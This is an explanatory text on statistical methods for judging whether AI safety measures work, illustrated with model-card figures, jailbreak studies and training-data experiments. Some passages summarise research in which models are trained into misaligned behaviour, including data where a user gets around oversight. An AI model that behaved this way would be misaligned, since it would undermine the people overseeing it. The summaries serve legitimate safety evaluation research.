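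Such a comparison can hide real progress. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% on the simulated self-harm conversations in March but 81.6% in August, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1%. Comparing Sol's score with the March figure would show no improvement, but the August card alone shows a failure rate of 9.9% for Sol, down from 18.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant.

The same card shows a gain that partly disappeared. An update in June 2026 raised GPT-5.5 Instant's self-harm score from 85.2% to 96.7%. Sol replaced that model in early August and scored 90.1%, so more than half of the gain was lost within two months. OpenAI reports that this decline is statistically significant. It did not see an increase in undesirable responses during its online experiments and said it would investigate the discrepancy. In the May card, emotional reliance failures rose from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 to 3.7% for GPT-5.5, but that change was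 not statistically significant.

OpenAI has kept changing its measurements. The GPT-6 Astra card reports a "safe completion rate" and repeats the warning about earlier cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists a new test, MentalHealthBench, alongside the simulated conversations.

On balance, the large improvement of October 2025 seems to have lasted. Mental health scores were higher in December than in October, and most of the gain on emotional reliance remained. But this doesn't show that the October update had a lasting effect. Each later model had its own training, so the December score might have been just as high without the October update.

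### Interrupted time series

A series of measurements can do more than two snapshots. With an *interrupted time series*, as in the Connecticut study, a researcher can compare the values after an intervention with the trend projected from the earlier ones. In words, the usual model is

outcome = starting level + prior trend + change in level + change in trend + error

and in symbols,

yₜ = b₀ + b₁t + b₂Dₜ + b₃Dₜ(t − T) + eₜ

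Here t counts the months from the start of the series, and T is the first month after the intervention. D is 0 before the intervention and 1 from month T onward, so the b₂ and b₃ terms apply only after the intervention. The starting level is b₀, and b₁ is the monthly change that was already under way. b₂ is the size of any jump or drop in the outcome at the intervention, and b₃ is the difference between the monthly change after the intervention and the monthly change before it. The error e is whatever the other terms don't explain.

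The counterfactual is the first part of the formula, b₀ + b₁t, continued past the intervention. The estimated effect in any later month is b₂ + b₃(t − T), which can grow, shrink or change sign over time. Researchers should therefore report the effect at stated times, such as one month and six months after the intervention, as well as the immediate drop.

Shadish and colleagues give a nearly ideal example of a change in level. In March 1974, the telephone company Cincinnati Bell began charging 20 cents for each call to local directory assistance, and calls dropped immediately. The series had 180 observations and the number of calls had been high for years, so regression to the mean could not explain the drop. A change in trend is harder to interpret because it emerges slowly. In Canada, reports to the police had been roughly flat apart from a summer peak, but they began to climb after the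 country reformed its sexual assault laws in 1983. The reform had also redefined the offenses, so the researchers had to check whether new categories of case could account for the increase. They could identify too few such cases to explain it.

Effects can also begin late. In the Detroit study, drinking began to fall faster about seven months after the label law took effect. The law applied only to newly produced containers, and women's awareness of the labels didn't rise until the fourth month, so some delay made sense. Without such a reason, waiting longer for a change gives other events more time to cause it. Researchers should therefore decide when they expect the effect to begin before they look at the data. If an AI update reaches users gradually, they might choose the date when most users have it.

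### A worked example

Suppose a company records the number of harmful responses per 1,000 sensitive conversations and introduces a filter after the sixth month.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 12.0 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The average is 10.75 for the first six months and 7.75 for the last six. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore shows a fall of 28%.

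With month 1 as t = 0, the starting level is 12.0 and the prior trend is −0.5 a month. The model projects a steady fall from 9.0 in month 7 to 6.5 in month 12, and the observed values match this projection exactly. The changes in level and trend are both zero, so the estimated effect of the filter is zero.

Suppose instead that the rate had dropped to 6.0 in month 7 and stayed there. The average would be 44% lower than before, and a chart would seem to show a lasting improvement. But the rate would be 3.0 below the projection in month 7 and only 0.5 below it in month 12, a change in level of −3.0 and a change in trend of +0.5 a month. By month 13 the projection would also reach 6.0, and the effect would be gone. The filter would have brought the improvement forward by six months, which is still a benefit, but it wouldn't have lowered the rate permanently.

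The answer depends on assuming that the rate falls in a straight line. It can't do so indefinitely, because the line reaches zero in month 25 and is negative after that. If the analyst instead assumed that the rate fell by a constant percentage each month, a curve fitted to the first six months would project slightly higher rates for the last six. In the original example, the useless filter would then appear to have cut the rate by about 5%. The analyst can't tell from six earlier measurements whether the line or the curve is right, and the choice matters more the further ahead the analyst projects.

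### Correlated errors, enough measurements and false dates

In real data, the noise in one month often resembles the noise in the month before. If a news story brings many distressed users to a chatbot in March, some of them will still be using it in April. Statisticians call this *autocorrelation*. Each new month therefore adds less information than an independent observation would, which is why Shadish and colleagues warn against using an ordinary t-test to compare the periods before and after an intervention.

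A common approximation shows how much this can matter. If each error has a correlation of ρ with the one before it, and the correlation dies away steadily, the average of n measurements is about as precise as the average of

n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 24 months are worth about eight. In a long series, a test that ignored this and aimed for a false alarm rate of 5% would actually give false alarms about 26% of the time. Researchers can include the correlation in the model or use standard errors that allow for it, but they first have to estimate it, which takes data.

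The textbook figure for that purpose is about 100 measurements, and the Detroit study had 63 monthly ones. Shadish and colleagues do not treat 100 as a fixed minimum, because the number needed depends on the noise, any seasonal pattern, where the intervention falls in the series and how many months back the correlations reach. They also argue that even a short series rules out more rival explanations than a single measurement before and after.

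An AI company would need more than eight years to collect 100 monthly measurements, or about two years for 100 weekly ones. Collecting 100 daily measurements would take just over three months, but daily measurements follow a weekly cycle and resemble their neighbors more closely than monthly ones do. Three months of data also can't show seasonal patterns, however often the company measures. After the October 2025 update, even a daily series would have had only 40 points before OpenAI published the card for the next model.

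An analyst can test a method without extra data by pretending that the intervention happened on an earlier date, running the same analysis and seeing whether it finds an "effect". In the worked example, a false date after month 3 splits the first six months into averages of 11.5 and 10.0. The simple comparison shows a 13% fall even though the filter was not yet in place, while the time series model correctly estimates no effect. In a longer series, the analyst can try many false dates, using only data from before the real intervention. If a quarter of them produce effects as large as the one found at the real date, that effect is not unusual.

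Such a check can fail even when the intervention worked. California's Proposition 99, passed in 1988, raised the tax on cigarettes and paid for campaigns against smoking. Linden's *Challenges to validity in single-group interrupted time series analysis* also finds breaks in the trend at false dates, in 1983 and 1985, and cigarette sales were falling about as fast between 1983 and 1989 as they did afterward. But once the law was in place, sales fell much faster in California than in Colorado, Idaho and Montana, which had matched it closely until then. The breaks at false dates therefore showed only that California's own series couldn't settle whether the law worked.

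### Seventeen events involving autonomous vehicles

Abraham and colleagues applied a before-and-after design to 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, taken from the AI Incident Database, which collects media reports. For each of 17 events, they compared the average level of incidents in the six months before with the average in the six months after. The events were three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. After they corrected for testing so many events, none of the differences was statistically significant.

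This is not evidence that regulation and company decisions made no difference. The database has about 0.6 incidents a month, or three or four in six months, and 57% of the months have none. If there were four incidents in total, all four would fall before the event one time in 16 by chance alone. So a measure that ended all incidents would often fail to reach the usual 5% threshold, even before any correction for the other 16 tests.

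The windows also overlap. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, and Uber suspended testing within nine days. The study lists the crash and the suspension as separate events but measures both over the same months, so both show the same fall of 0.68 standard deviations. It also reports a rise of 1.97 standard deviations after a federal policy from September 2017, and the six months after that policy are roughly the six months before the Uber crash. A busy period between two events can make the earlier one look harmful and the later one look helpful.

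The researchers attribute the null result to how quickly companies react to fatal crashes. They argue that a six-month window captures both the shock and the response, which is plausible for Uber.

Across all 17 events, however, incidents moved in the expected direction six times, moved the other way eight times and barely changed three times, which is roughly what chance would produce.

The outcome is also a poor measure of harm. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days, and Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the database. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting made little difference. When Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell to almost none, but the counts based on media reports rose because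 coverage of the company had spiked.

A count of incidents also doesn't account for how much people use the technology. If a new rule halved the number of incidents per mile while companies doubled their mileage, the count would stay the same. Based on California's mileage records for December 2020 to November 2024, incidents per mile fell, though the decline could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that media reports alone can't measure risk, and their study supports that conclusion much better than it supports any claim about the 17 events. A stronger design would use the mandatory collision reports, divide their number by miles driven and model the trend before each event.

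Their parallel analysis of deepfakes did find a significant fall after a TikTok policy in August 2020. Recorded deepfake incidents were close to zero at the time, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers adjusted for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools.

### What a single series can't rule out

As the Connecticut case showed, even a long series can't rule out another event at the same time as the intervention. Florida relaxed its motorcycle helmet law in July 2000. Motorcycle deaths, which had been declining since 1975, then jumped and kept rising, and several studies attributed the increase to the new law. Linden found that motorcycle registrations had also started to climb in 2000, and that deaths had risen similarly in states that kept their laws. The 25 years of earlier data ruled out regression to the mean, but they didn't show that riding was becoming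 more popular across the country.

Linden concludes that a single series may be no better than a simple before-and-after comparison for establishing cause. Shadish and colleagues rate the design much more highly, partly because they differ from Linden on which cases to expect. Unlike a simple comparison, a long series accounts for a steady prior trend and an unusually bad starting month. It can also be convincing when the effect is large and immediate and nothing else changed, as in Cincinnati. With AI products, something else has usually changed, because developers update models, filters and routing every few weeks.

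A new grader, a new reporting form or a change in who uses the product can also produce a sudden break in the data that will be included in the estimated effect. When OpenAI brought GPT-5.6 to ChatGPT in August 2026, it expanded access at the same time, so a shift in the rate of harmful conversations could reflect different users as well as a different model.

Linden suggests introducing and withdrawing the intervention several times when there is no comparison group. A company could alternate two weeks with a filter on and two weeks with it off, and check whether the outcome changes with each switch. An unrelated event might coincide with one switch, but is unlikely to coincide with all of them. This works only if the effect disappears soon after the filter is turned off, and a company may reasonably refuse to remove a protection against serious harm just to measure it.

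## Adding a comparison group or a comparison outcome

To separate an intervention's effect from the effects of other events in the same month, researchers need a comparison that was exposed to those events but not targeted by the intervention. It could be a group of users who didn't yet have a new filter, or a type of harm the filter wasn't designed to reduce.

### Difference-in-differences

The basic method subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the treated group:

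effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose a company introduces a filter in one country but not in another. Harmful responses fall from 20 to 14 per 1,000 sensitive conversations in the first country and from 10 to 6 in the second. In a before-and-after comparison, the filter's estimated effect is the whole fall of 6. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the fall of 4 in the country without the filter, which leaves an estimated reduction of 2 per 1,000.

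The two countries don't have to start at the same rate. They do have to be places where the rate would have changed by the same amount without the filter, an assumption called *parallel trends*. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, write it as

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0]

Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) are the outcomes in the earlier and later periods without the intervention. D is 1 for the treated group and 0 for the comparison group. Everything on the right is observable. On the left, Y₂(0) is the counterfactual, which we calculate using the assumption. In the example, it is 20 − 4 = 16.

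The method also assumes that the intervention has no effect before it starts. If the company announces the filter early and some people with harmful aims leave before it starts, the "before" rate will already be lower and the estimated effect will be too small. The method further assumes that treating one group doesn't affect the other, which is hard to guarantee online.

The answer can also depend on the scale, such as whether changes are measured in absolute or percentage terms. The comparison country's rate fell by 4, or 40%. Without the filter, the treated country's rate would have reached 16 if it had also fallen by 4, but 12 if it had also fallen by 40%. The observed rate of 14 therefore makes the filter look helpful on the absolute scale and harmful on the percentage scale. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) proves that the parallel-trends assumption holds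 on every such scale only if a parallel-trends condition holds for the whole distribution of untreated outcomes, not just for the average. In practice, the choice of scale matters much less when the two groups start at similar rates.

### What earlier data can show

Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the intervention. If they didn't, there is little reason to expect that they would have done so afterward without it. Similar earlier trends make the assumption more believable but don't prove it. Roth and colleagues point out that these checks often have little statistical power, so they can miss a real difference in trends. Reporting only the analyses that pass the check also introduces selection bias. Trends that were parallel before the intervention can still separate later, for instance if a competitor launches a popular product in only one of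 the two countries.

A difference that appears shortly before the launch may mean either that the trends weren't parallel or that the intervention had started to work early. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) starts from the fact that the earlier data look the same in both cases.

*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) has this problem. It estimates how Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above search results, affected activity on Reddit, using adult forums as the comparison for ordinary ones. The gap in comments between the two was significantly different in May and June 2024 from the gap in July. The researchers attribute this to early exposure, because Overviews first launched in May. That is plausible for comments, but the gap in the number of people commenting was already different in March and April,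 before Overviews had launched anywhere, so early exposure can't be the whole explanation. The researchers reply that this earlier trend ran opposite to their estimated effect and so can't have inflated it.

Since no test can prove the assumption, a better question is how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. A common approach, which *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) attributes to Rambachan and Roth, assumes that the later violation of parallel trends is at most M times the largest one seen before the intervention. Suppose the two measurements in the filter example are a month apart, and the gap between the countries had never changed by more than 1 per 1,000 in a month. With M = 1, the true effect is between −3 and −1. With M = 2, it is between −4 and 0. The filter therefore still looks helpful unless the trends diverged at least twice as much as they ever had before. (These ranges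 leave out sampling error, which would widen them.)

Researchers can also use the average earlier violation instead of the largest, or limit how much the difference in trends may change from one period to the next. *Bayesian Sensitivity Analyses for Policy Evaluation with Difference-in-Differences* (2025) also describes the second option. All three approaches need several measurements from before the intervention, because with only one there are no earlier violations to compare with.

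### When groups get the intervention at different times

Companies often launch a feature in one region after another. This gives researchers more comparisons, but the standard way of combining them can produce badly wrong estimates. Suppose region A gets a filter in month 2 and region B gets it in month 3, and the filter becomes more effective over time while nothing else changes.

| Harmful responses per 1,000 | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
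|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Region B | 10 | 10 | 8 |

From month 1 to month 2, A's rate falls by 2 and B's doesn't change, so the comparison correctly gives an effect of −2. From month 2 to month 3, B gets the filter and its rate also falls by 2, but A's rate falls by 4 as its own filter improves. With A as the comparison group, the filter seems to have raised B's rate by 2.

The usual regression for such data, called *two-way fixed effects*, adjusts for each region's and each month's average. Here it weights the two comparisons equally and estimates an effect of zero, although the filter reduced harm everywhere it was used. Econometricians call the second kind of comparison "forbidden" because it uses a group that already has the intervention as if it were untreated.

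Newer methods avoid the problem by estimating the counterfactual only from groups that don't yet have the intervention. *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) applied two of them to 1,430 published estimates from 116 economics papers. The sign of the estimate changed in 12.0% of comparisons with one method and 14.9% with the other. Many of these reversals were probably noise, since only 2.8% and 3.9% of comparisons had both a sign change and a statistically significant difference between the old and new estimates. The newer methods were less precise, with standard errors 9% and 40% larger on average.

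The problem seems worse in research on companies. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) repeated the exercise on 355 estimates from two business journals and found sign changes in 18.0% and 25.1% of comparisons. The sign changes were concentrated in data where units came and went, in designs where every unit eventually got the intervention, and in a few papers. An AI company's user data will often have the first two features. Only about 30 papers contributed to these comparisons, though, and dropping one could change the results considerably.

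The simplest protection is to leave at least one region without the filter until the study ends. In the example, no method can recover the effect in month 3 from the table alone, because every region has the filter by then.

### Comparisons for an AI product

*Regions or account types that get the change later* are often the closest match, because their users have the same model and read much of the same news. But users in the treated group can also easily switch to them. Suppose two equal groups of accounts each make 500 harmful requests a month, and a filter in one group moves 100 of those requests to the other. The treated group now makes 400 and the comparison group 600, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of −200, although the total hasn't changed. Spillovers can also hide a benefit, for example if the company uses what it learns from the filter to block the same attackers in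 both groups.

Spillovers are less likely with *rival products*, but parallel trends are harder to defend. *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (2026) studies how counselors on a Chinese mental health platform responded when it introduced AI in February 2023. The researchers used a competing platform as the comparison because the AI was less likely to affect counselors there than on the first platform's second forum, which had no AI. They also compared the counselors' activity with the same months of 2022, which accounts for seasonal patterns but not for other changes in 2023. A rival is a poor comparison for a strict filter, because people the filter turns away may move to the rival. Rivals may also copy a successful safety feature within weeks.

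An *unchanged model* that a company still offers alongside the new one can serve as a comparison group, because its users are exposed to the same news over the same period. But users choose between the models, so if people who dislike the new model's refusals switch back to the old one, some harmful requests will move with them. Companies may also put the same classifiers around both models, in which case the old model isn't really untreated.

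*Harm categories that the intervention did not target* can serve as comparison outcomes. They come from the same users and the same model, so a change in who uses the product should affect them too. But training a model to respond better to distress may also change how it answers other sensitive requests, and if the model refuses a request, the user may rephrase it so that it falls into another category.

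### A warning on Google Search

The closest example of such a study for an online safety measure comes from Google, whose search engine shows a warning to people who search for child sexual abuse material. On February 12, 2025, the company changed the warning in several countries. The old version mainly gave instructions for reporting such material, and the new one emphasized the consequences of looking for it and linked to therapy.

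*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine countries that got the new warning with five European countries that had no warning. The share of people who made another search for such material in the same session fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to the comparison countries (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). When the treated group included only European countries, the fall was 5.6 points.

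They also tried a comparison within the treated countries, using languages in which the warning didn't appear, such as Spanish in the United States. They dropped this comparison because the trends before the warning weren't parallel. Ten other countries got a smaller change to the warning, but they didn't estimate its effect because they had no suitable comparison group.

The main comparison passed its check for parallel trends, but that check is weak because the data start only 26 days before the launch. Google's privacy rules limited the data to the previous 90 days, and the team didn't agree on comparison countries until April 17, two months after the launch. Choosing the countries before the launch would have allowed a longer baseline and removed any worry that the results influenced the choice.

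Outside events can disturb a comparison group. In the fifth and sixth weeks after the launch, the effect seemed to shrink, and the researchers traced this to news in two of the five comparison countries, mainly the arrest of a former politician in Denmark. Many people there probably searched once out of curiosity and stopped, which looks like the behavior the warning was meant to produce. Similar news in the treated countries would have made the warning look more effective than it was. Roth and colleagues caution that the usual standard errors can be unreliable with so few groups, so the uncertainty may be larger than the published interval.

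Despite these weaknesses, the result is fairly convincing. The fall appeared about two weeks after the launch and seemed to stabilize from the seventh week. But the result measures the benefit of the new wording over the old, not the benefit of having a warning at all. It also doesn't show whether people who stopped searching on Google continued somewhere else.

### Comparison outcomes in OpenAI's table

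Epidemiologists call a comparison outcome a *negative control outcome*. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) write that a valid one must be unaffected by the intervention and open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. They advise researchers to decide in advance how similar the biases need to be and what result would count as no effect.

The simplest correction subtracts the change in the comparison outcome from the change in the target outcome. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) describes this as a form of difference-in-differences. Its key assumption is that the bias is the same size in both outcomes, which is especially doubtful when they are measured on different scales.

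OpenAI published enough figures to try this on its October 2025 update. The table gives the share of safe responses from the August and October versions of GPT-5. The first nine categories were not main targets of the update, so they can serve as comparison outcomes.

| Category | August | October | Change in points | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent hate | 80.0% | 85.3% | +5.3 | −27% |
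| Personal data | 87.6% | 90.8% | +3.2 | −26% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% | +5.3 | −15% |
| Sexual exploitation | 78.5% | 91.0% | +12.5 | −58% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 90.6% | 95.9% | +5.3 | −56% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% | −0.8 | +12% |
| Threatening hate | 78.0% | 79.1% | +1.1 | −5% |
| Non-violent illicit activity | 72.0% | 80.0% | +8.0 | −29% |
| Violent illicit activity | 78.2% | 83.4% | +5.2 | −24% |
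| **Average of these nine** | 80.4% | 85.4% | +5.0 | −25% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | +5.9 | −47% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | +8.5 | −44% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | +46.9 | −95% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | +65.3 | −90% |

Subtracting the average gain of 5.0 points leaves 60.3 points for mental health and 41.9 for emotional reliance. General improvement in the model's behavior therefore explains little of those gains. For self-harm, only 0.9 points remain for intent and 3.5 for instructions.

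The self-harm results look better in relative terms. If failures on the intent test had fallen by 25%, like the average of the nine, they would have gone from 12.6% to about 9.4%. They fell to 6.7%, which is 29% lower than that. On the instructions test, the failure rate was 11.0% instead of the 14.6% the same calculation gives, or 25% lower. So the update either did almost nothing extra for self-harm or removed another quarter or more of the failures, depending on whether we compare absolute or relative changes.

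The scales give different results because the self-harm scores started with comparatively few failures. A 5-point gain removes 40% of the failures in a category that starts at 12.6%, but only 14% in one that starts at 34.7%. The relative scale seems more sensible near the ceiling, because a category with 4% failures can't improve by 5 points. But relative changes varied widely among the nine, from a fall of 58% to a rise of 12%, so their average is only a rough guide.

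Bots and colleagues describe a method that uses the spread of results across many negative controls to estimate how much results vary when there is no real effect. Its developers used 37 controls in one example and 67 in another, so nine are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the gains in the nine categories have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and both self-harm gains are within one standard deviation of the average. On the relative scale, two of the nine categories improved more than either self-harm test. This table therefore gives little evidence that self-harm responses improved more than safety in general. OpenAI's announcement reported a larger gain on a separate self-harm test, from 77% to 91%. Subtracting the comparison gain would leave about 9 points.

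The subtracted figures may not equal the effect of the update, partly because all the categories shared the same training. If training on distress also taught the model to handle other sensitive requests better, the nine comparison categories were partly treated, and subtracting their gains removes some of the real benefit. All of the self-harm improvement could have come from the update, even though the other categories improved by a similar amount.

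The tests also differ. All of them targeted failures, but the nine comparison tests are older and presumably targeted the failures of earlier models. Selection may therefore have inflated the gains on the two new tests, for mental health and emotional reliance, more than the gains on the comparison tests, and subtracting the comparison gains wouldn't remove the excess. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it reran the August model on the older tests. If it reused old scores, a change in the grader could account for some of the 5 points.

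A comparison outcome that doesn't change doesn't prove that a study is free of bias. Penning de Vries and Groenwold note that two biases can cancel out in the comparison outcome but not in the target outcome, and that a small bias in one can accompany a large bias in the other. The comparison is most useful for mental health and emotional reliance, where the gains are so much larger than the others that no plausible adjustment for general improvement would remove them.

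### Synthetic control

Sometimes no single comparison group follows the treated group closely, but a mixture of several does. *Synthetic control* chooses the mixture that best matches the treated group's outcome before the intervention. The estimated effect at time t is

effectₜ = Yₜ − (w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + wₙYₙₜ)

where Yₜ is the outcome in the treated group, Y₁ₜ to Yₙₜ are the outcomes in the untreated groups, and the weights w are never negative and add up to 1.

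Suppose a country has 10, 12 and 11 reports of harm in the three months before a new rule. Over the same months, one country without the rule has 8, 12 and 10 reports, and another has 12, 12 and 12. The average of these two countries matches the first country exactly, though neither does alone. If the two have 9 and 13 reports in the month after the rule, the synthetic figure is their average, 11. If the country with the rule has 8 reports that month, the estimated effect is −3.

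Three months are too few for a real study, because some of the many possible mixtures will fit by luck. The method also fails if the treated group is outside the range of all the others. It couldn't be used on OpenAI's table, which has only one measurement before the update. The 73% failure rate on the mental health test is also higher than in any of the nine comparison categories, so no weighted average of them could match it.

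*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used this method to study the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The House of Representatives passed the act on April 28, 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a major site for such images, shut down. The study treated the two events as one intervention and measured weekly activity on three other sites, using sections of the same sites devoted to other sexual content as comparison groups.

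Activity rose instead of falling. The section for fakes on one site, called Website A in the study, had about 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control. The section for AI-generated images on Website B had about 103 more, and a 4chan board where most sampled threads asked for such images had about 3,294 more.

To judge whether differences like these could be chance, the researchers ran a *placebo test*. They pretended that each comparison section in turn was the treated one and measured how far it drifted from its own synthetic control after April 28, relative to how well the two had matched before. On Website A, the real treated section had the largest relative drift of the 27 sections, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037. The 4chan test had only ten sections, so its p-value couldn't be below 0.10. The researchers counted the 4chan result as a significant increase, but it doesn't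 meet the usual 5% standard. The board had also just returned from an 11-day outage when the House voted.

The timing on Website A is also a problem, because activity began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or they may have been reacting to a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act that fell on March 16. When the researchers moved the start of the intervention to that date, the estimated increase was about the same. The increase therefore doesn't depend on the exact start date, but this test doesn't show what caused it.

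The results fit the authors' view that users moved from one site to another. They are weaker evidence about the law, because the closure of MrDeepfakes would probably have sent users to these sites even without the law. The study also doesn't subtract the posts that MrDeepfakes lost, so the increases elsewhere don't show that the total rose.

The choice of comparison group can also affect the result, and researchers can test this by changing the group. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates what happens after X attaches a user-written correction to a misleading post. Posts that never got a visible note might differ in content from those that did, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only comparison posts whose proposed notes had scored highly. The estimated effect on reposts barely changed, from −259 to between −254 and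 −262, and the estimated reductions in replies and likes grew somewhat. The noted and comparison posts may still differ in other ways, but the result doesn't seem to come from comparing posts with very different notes.

### An AI writing tool for petitions

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses several of these designs. In 2023 the petition site Change.org introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access from October 2, and users in Australia got it eleven weeks later. Researchers could therefore use Australia to estimate what would have happened in the other countries without the tool.

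The main analysis covers 279,131 petitions from the 65 weeks before any testing and the 11 weeks when access differed. The researchers left out the 26 weeks in between, when Change.org was trying the tool on an unknown share of users. They had registered this analysis in advance. Trends in Australia and the other countries had been similar before the testing began.

| Measure | Estimated effect of access | Relative to before |
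|---|---|---|
| Median length | +54 words | +49% |
| Median reading level | +1.5 school grades | +19% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +0.049 | +6% |
| Similarity between petitions | +0.056 | +23% |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | −2.5 percentage points (95% interval −6.4 to +1.3) | Not statistically significant |

The tool clearly changed the text, and independent raters found petitions from people with access to it better written and more persuasive. But there is no sign that these petitions attracted more support, and the interval rules out an increase of more than about 1.3 percentage points in the share of petitions that received a comment. A team that had measured only writing quality would probably have called the tool a success.

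These estimates measure the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. The researchers estimate that the tool wrote somewhat more than half of the petitions by people who had access, so its effect on a petition it wrote may be considerably larger. People in all four countries could also use ChatGPT or a similar product. That wouldn't bias the comparison if such use changed equally in each country, and the researchers found similar levels of use before the launch.

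Using Australia as the only comparison country is a weakness, because anything unusual there in those months would affect every estimate. For example, Australians voted in a national referendum on October 14, less than two weeks into the comparison. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their earlier trends were too different for ordinary difference-in-differences. The researchers included them in a synthetic control instead, and the results were consistent with the main analysis.

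They also tested whether the tool had attracted more people to the site. Even Australia's earlier trend didn't match on this measure, so they used a forecasting model based on earlier participation in the treated and untreated countries. The number of petition writers was 354 below the forecast, with a 95% interval from 2,167 below to 1,263 above. This is weaker evidence than the main analysis, and the interval is wide enough to include a modest change in either direction.

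The analysis most relevant to before-and-after claims covers 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access to the tool between their first and second petitions, the share whose petition got a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. In the researchers' model, their odds of getting a comment fell by 25%. On its own, that would suggest the tool did harm. But the odds also fell by about 17% among people who had no access either time, a change that was not statistically significant. Dividing the first group's odds ratio by the second's leaves a fall of about 9%, which could easily be due to chance.

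People who had access both times saw the largest fall, 34%. Corpus and colleagues attribute the general decline to regression to the mean, but they also conclude that access was associated with significantly worse outcomes for repeat writers. The comparison with the other two groups doesn't support the conclusion about access, because second petitions did worse whether or not the writer's access had changed.

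## Building a controlled test in the laboratory

Researchers who study a training method can create their own control by training a second model in the same way but without the intervention, whereas those who study users have to find a comparison group and hope that it resembles the treated one.

Comparing two released models is a poor substitute for a controlled test, because the training data, model size, training methods and safety work usually all change between releases. A larger model, for example, may recognize a manipulative request that a smaller one missed, even without new safety training.

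### What the test needs

Every model in the test should start from the same checkpoint. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took small models pretrained on 25 mixtures of data, with three pretraining runs per mixture, and applied the same safety training to each one in two separate runs. Two models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreak prompts (a correlation of 0.98). For models from different pretraining runs on identical data, the correlation was only 0.81. A treated model and a control model from different pretraining runs would therefore have different weak spots even if the safety data had no effect.

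The *control model* should get as much further training as the treated model, but on neutral data, because any further training can change how a model behaves. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes such a control. Its treated and control data each include about 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of conversations in which an AI gives advice. In the treated data, a user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. In the control data, the user might ask about gardening or planning a trip.

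Some controls match the treatment more closely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies training data that makes models misbehave in many unrelated situations. Nearly all of its harmful datasets have a control with the same prompts, subject and format, so only the answers differ. Most of these controls barely changed the models' behavior, but one shifted it by 0.275 on the study's scale. No other control shifted it by more than 0.090. Researchers therefore need to compare the control with the starting checkpoint as well as with the treated model.

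Another option is to add the same kind of data with the opposite content. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model trained on ordinary data chose misaligned answers to 45% of one set of questions. Adding text about well-behaved AI lowered this to 9%, and adding text about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. Simply adding more text about AI can't explain both results. The study also filtered the original data, with and without the added text, which separates the effects of the two interventions. Filtering alone lowered the rate to 31%, and filtering plus the text about well-behaved AI lowered it to 4%.

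Researchers should train several models per condition with different random seeds, then test them all with the same prompts, grader and settings. They also need *held-out tests*, which differ from the training data and which nobody has used to adjust the training. They should choose these tests before seeing any results, or they may report whichever test happened to improve.

### A worked example

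Suppose a model fails 22% of the cases in a safety test. Its developer trains three copies on new safety data, and they fail 4%, 6% and 8% of the cases, an average of 6%. Three more copies get the same amount of training on neutral data and fail 6%, 8% and 10%, an average of 8%.

The before-and-after drop is 16 points. The control models account for 14 of them, which leaves 2 points for the content of the safety data.

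The 16-point drop is still a real effect of the whole extra round of training. If the developer would otherwise have released the original model, users would get the full benefit. But the developer would be wrong to credit the safety data with the whole drop, and could waste a lot of money collecting more of that data.

Even the 2 points are uncertain. With three runs per condition and this much variation, the 95% interval runs from 6.5 points fewer failures to 2.5 points more. There are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, and in five of them the first group's average is at least 2 points lower than the second's. So if the safety data had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favor would still arise a quarter of the time. With one run per condition, the developer could have found anything from a 6-point benefit (4% against 10%) to a 2-point harm (8% against 6%).

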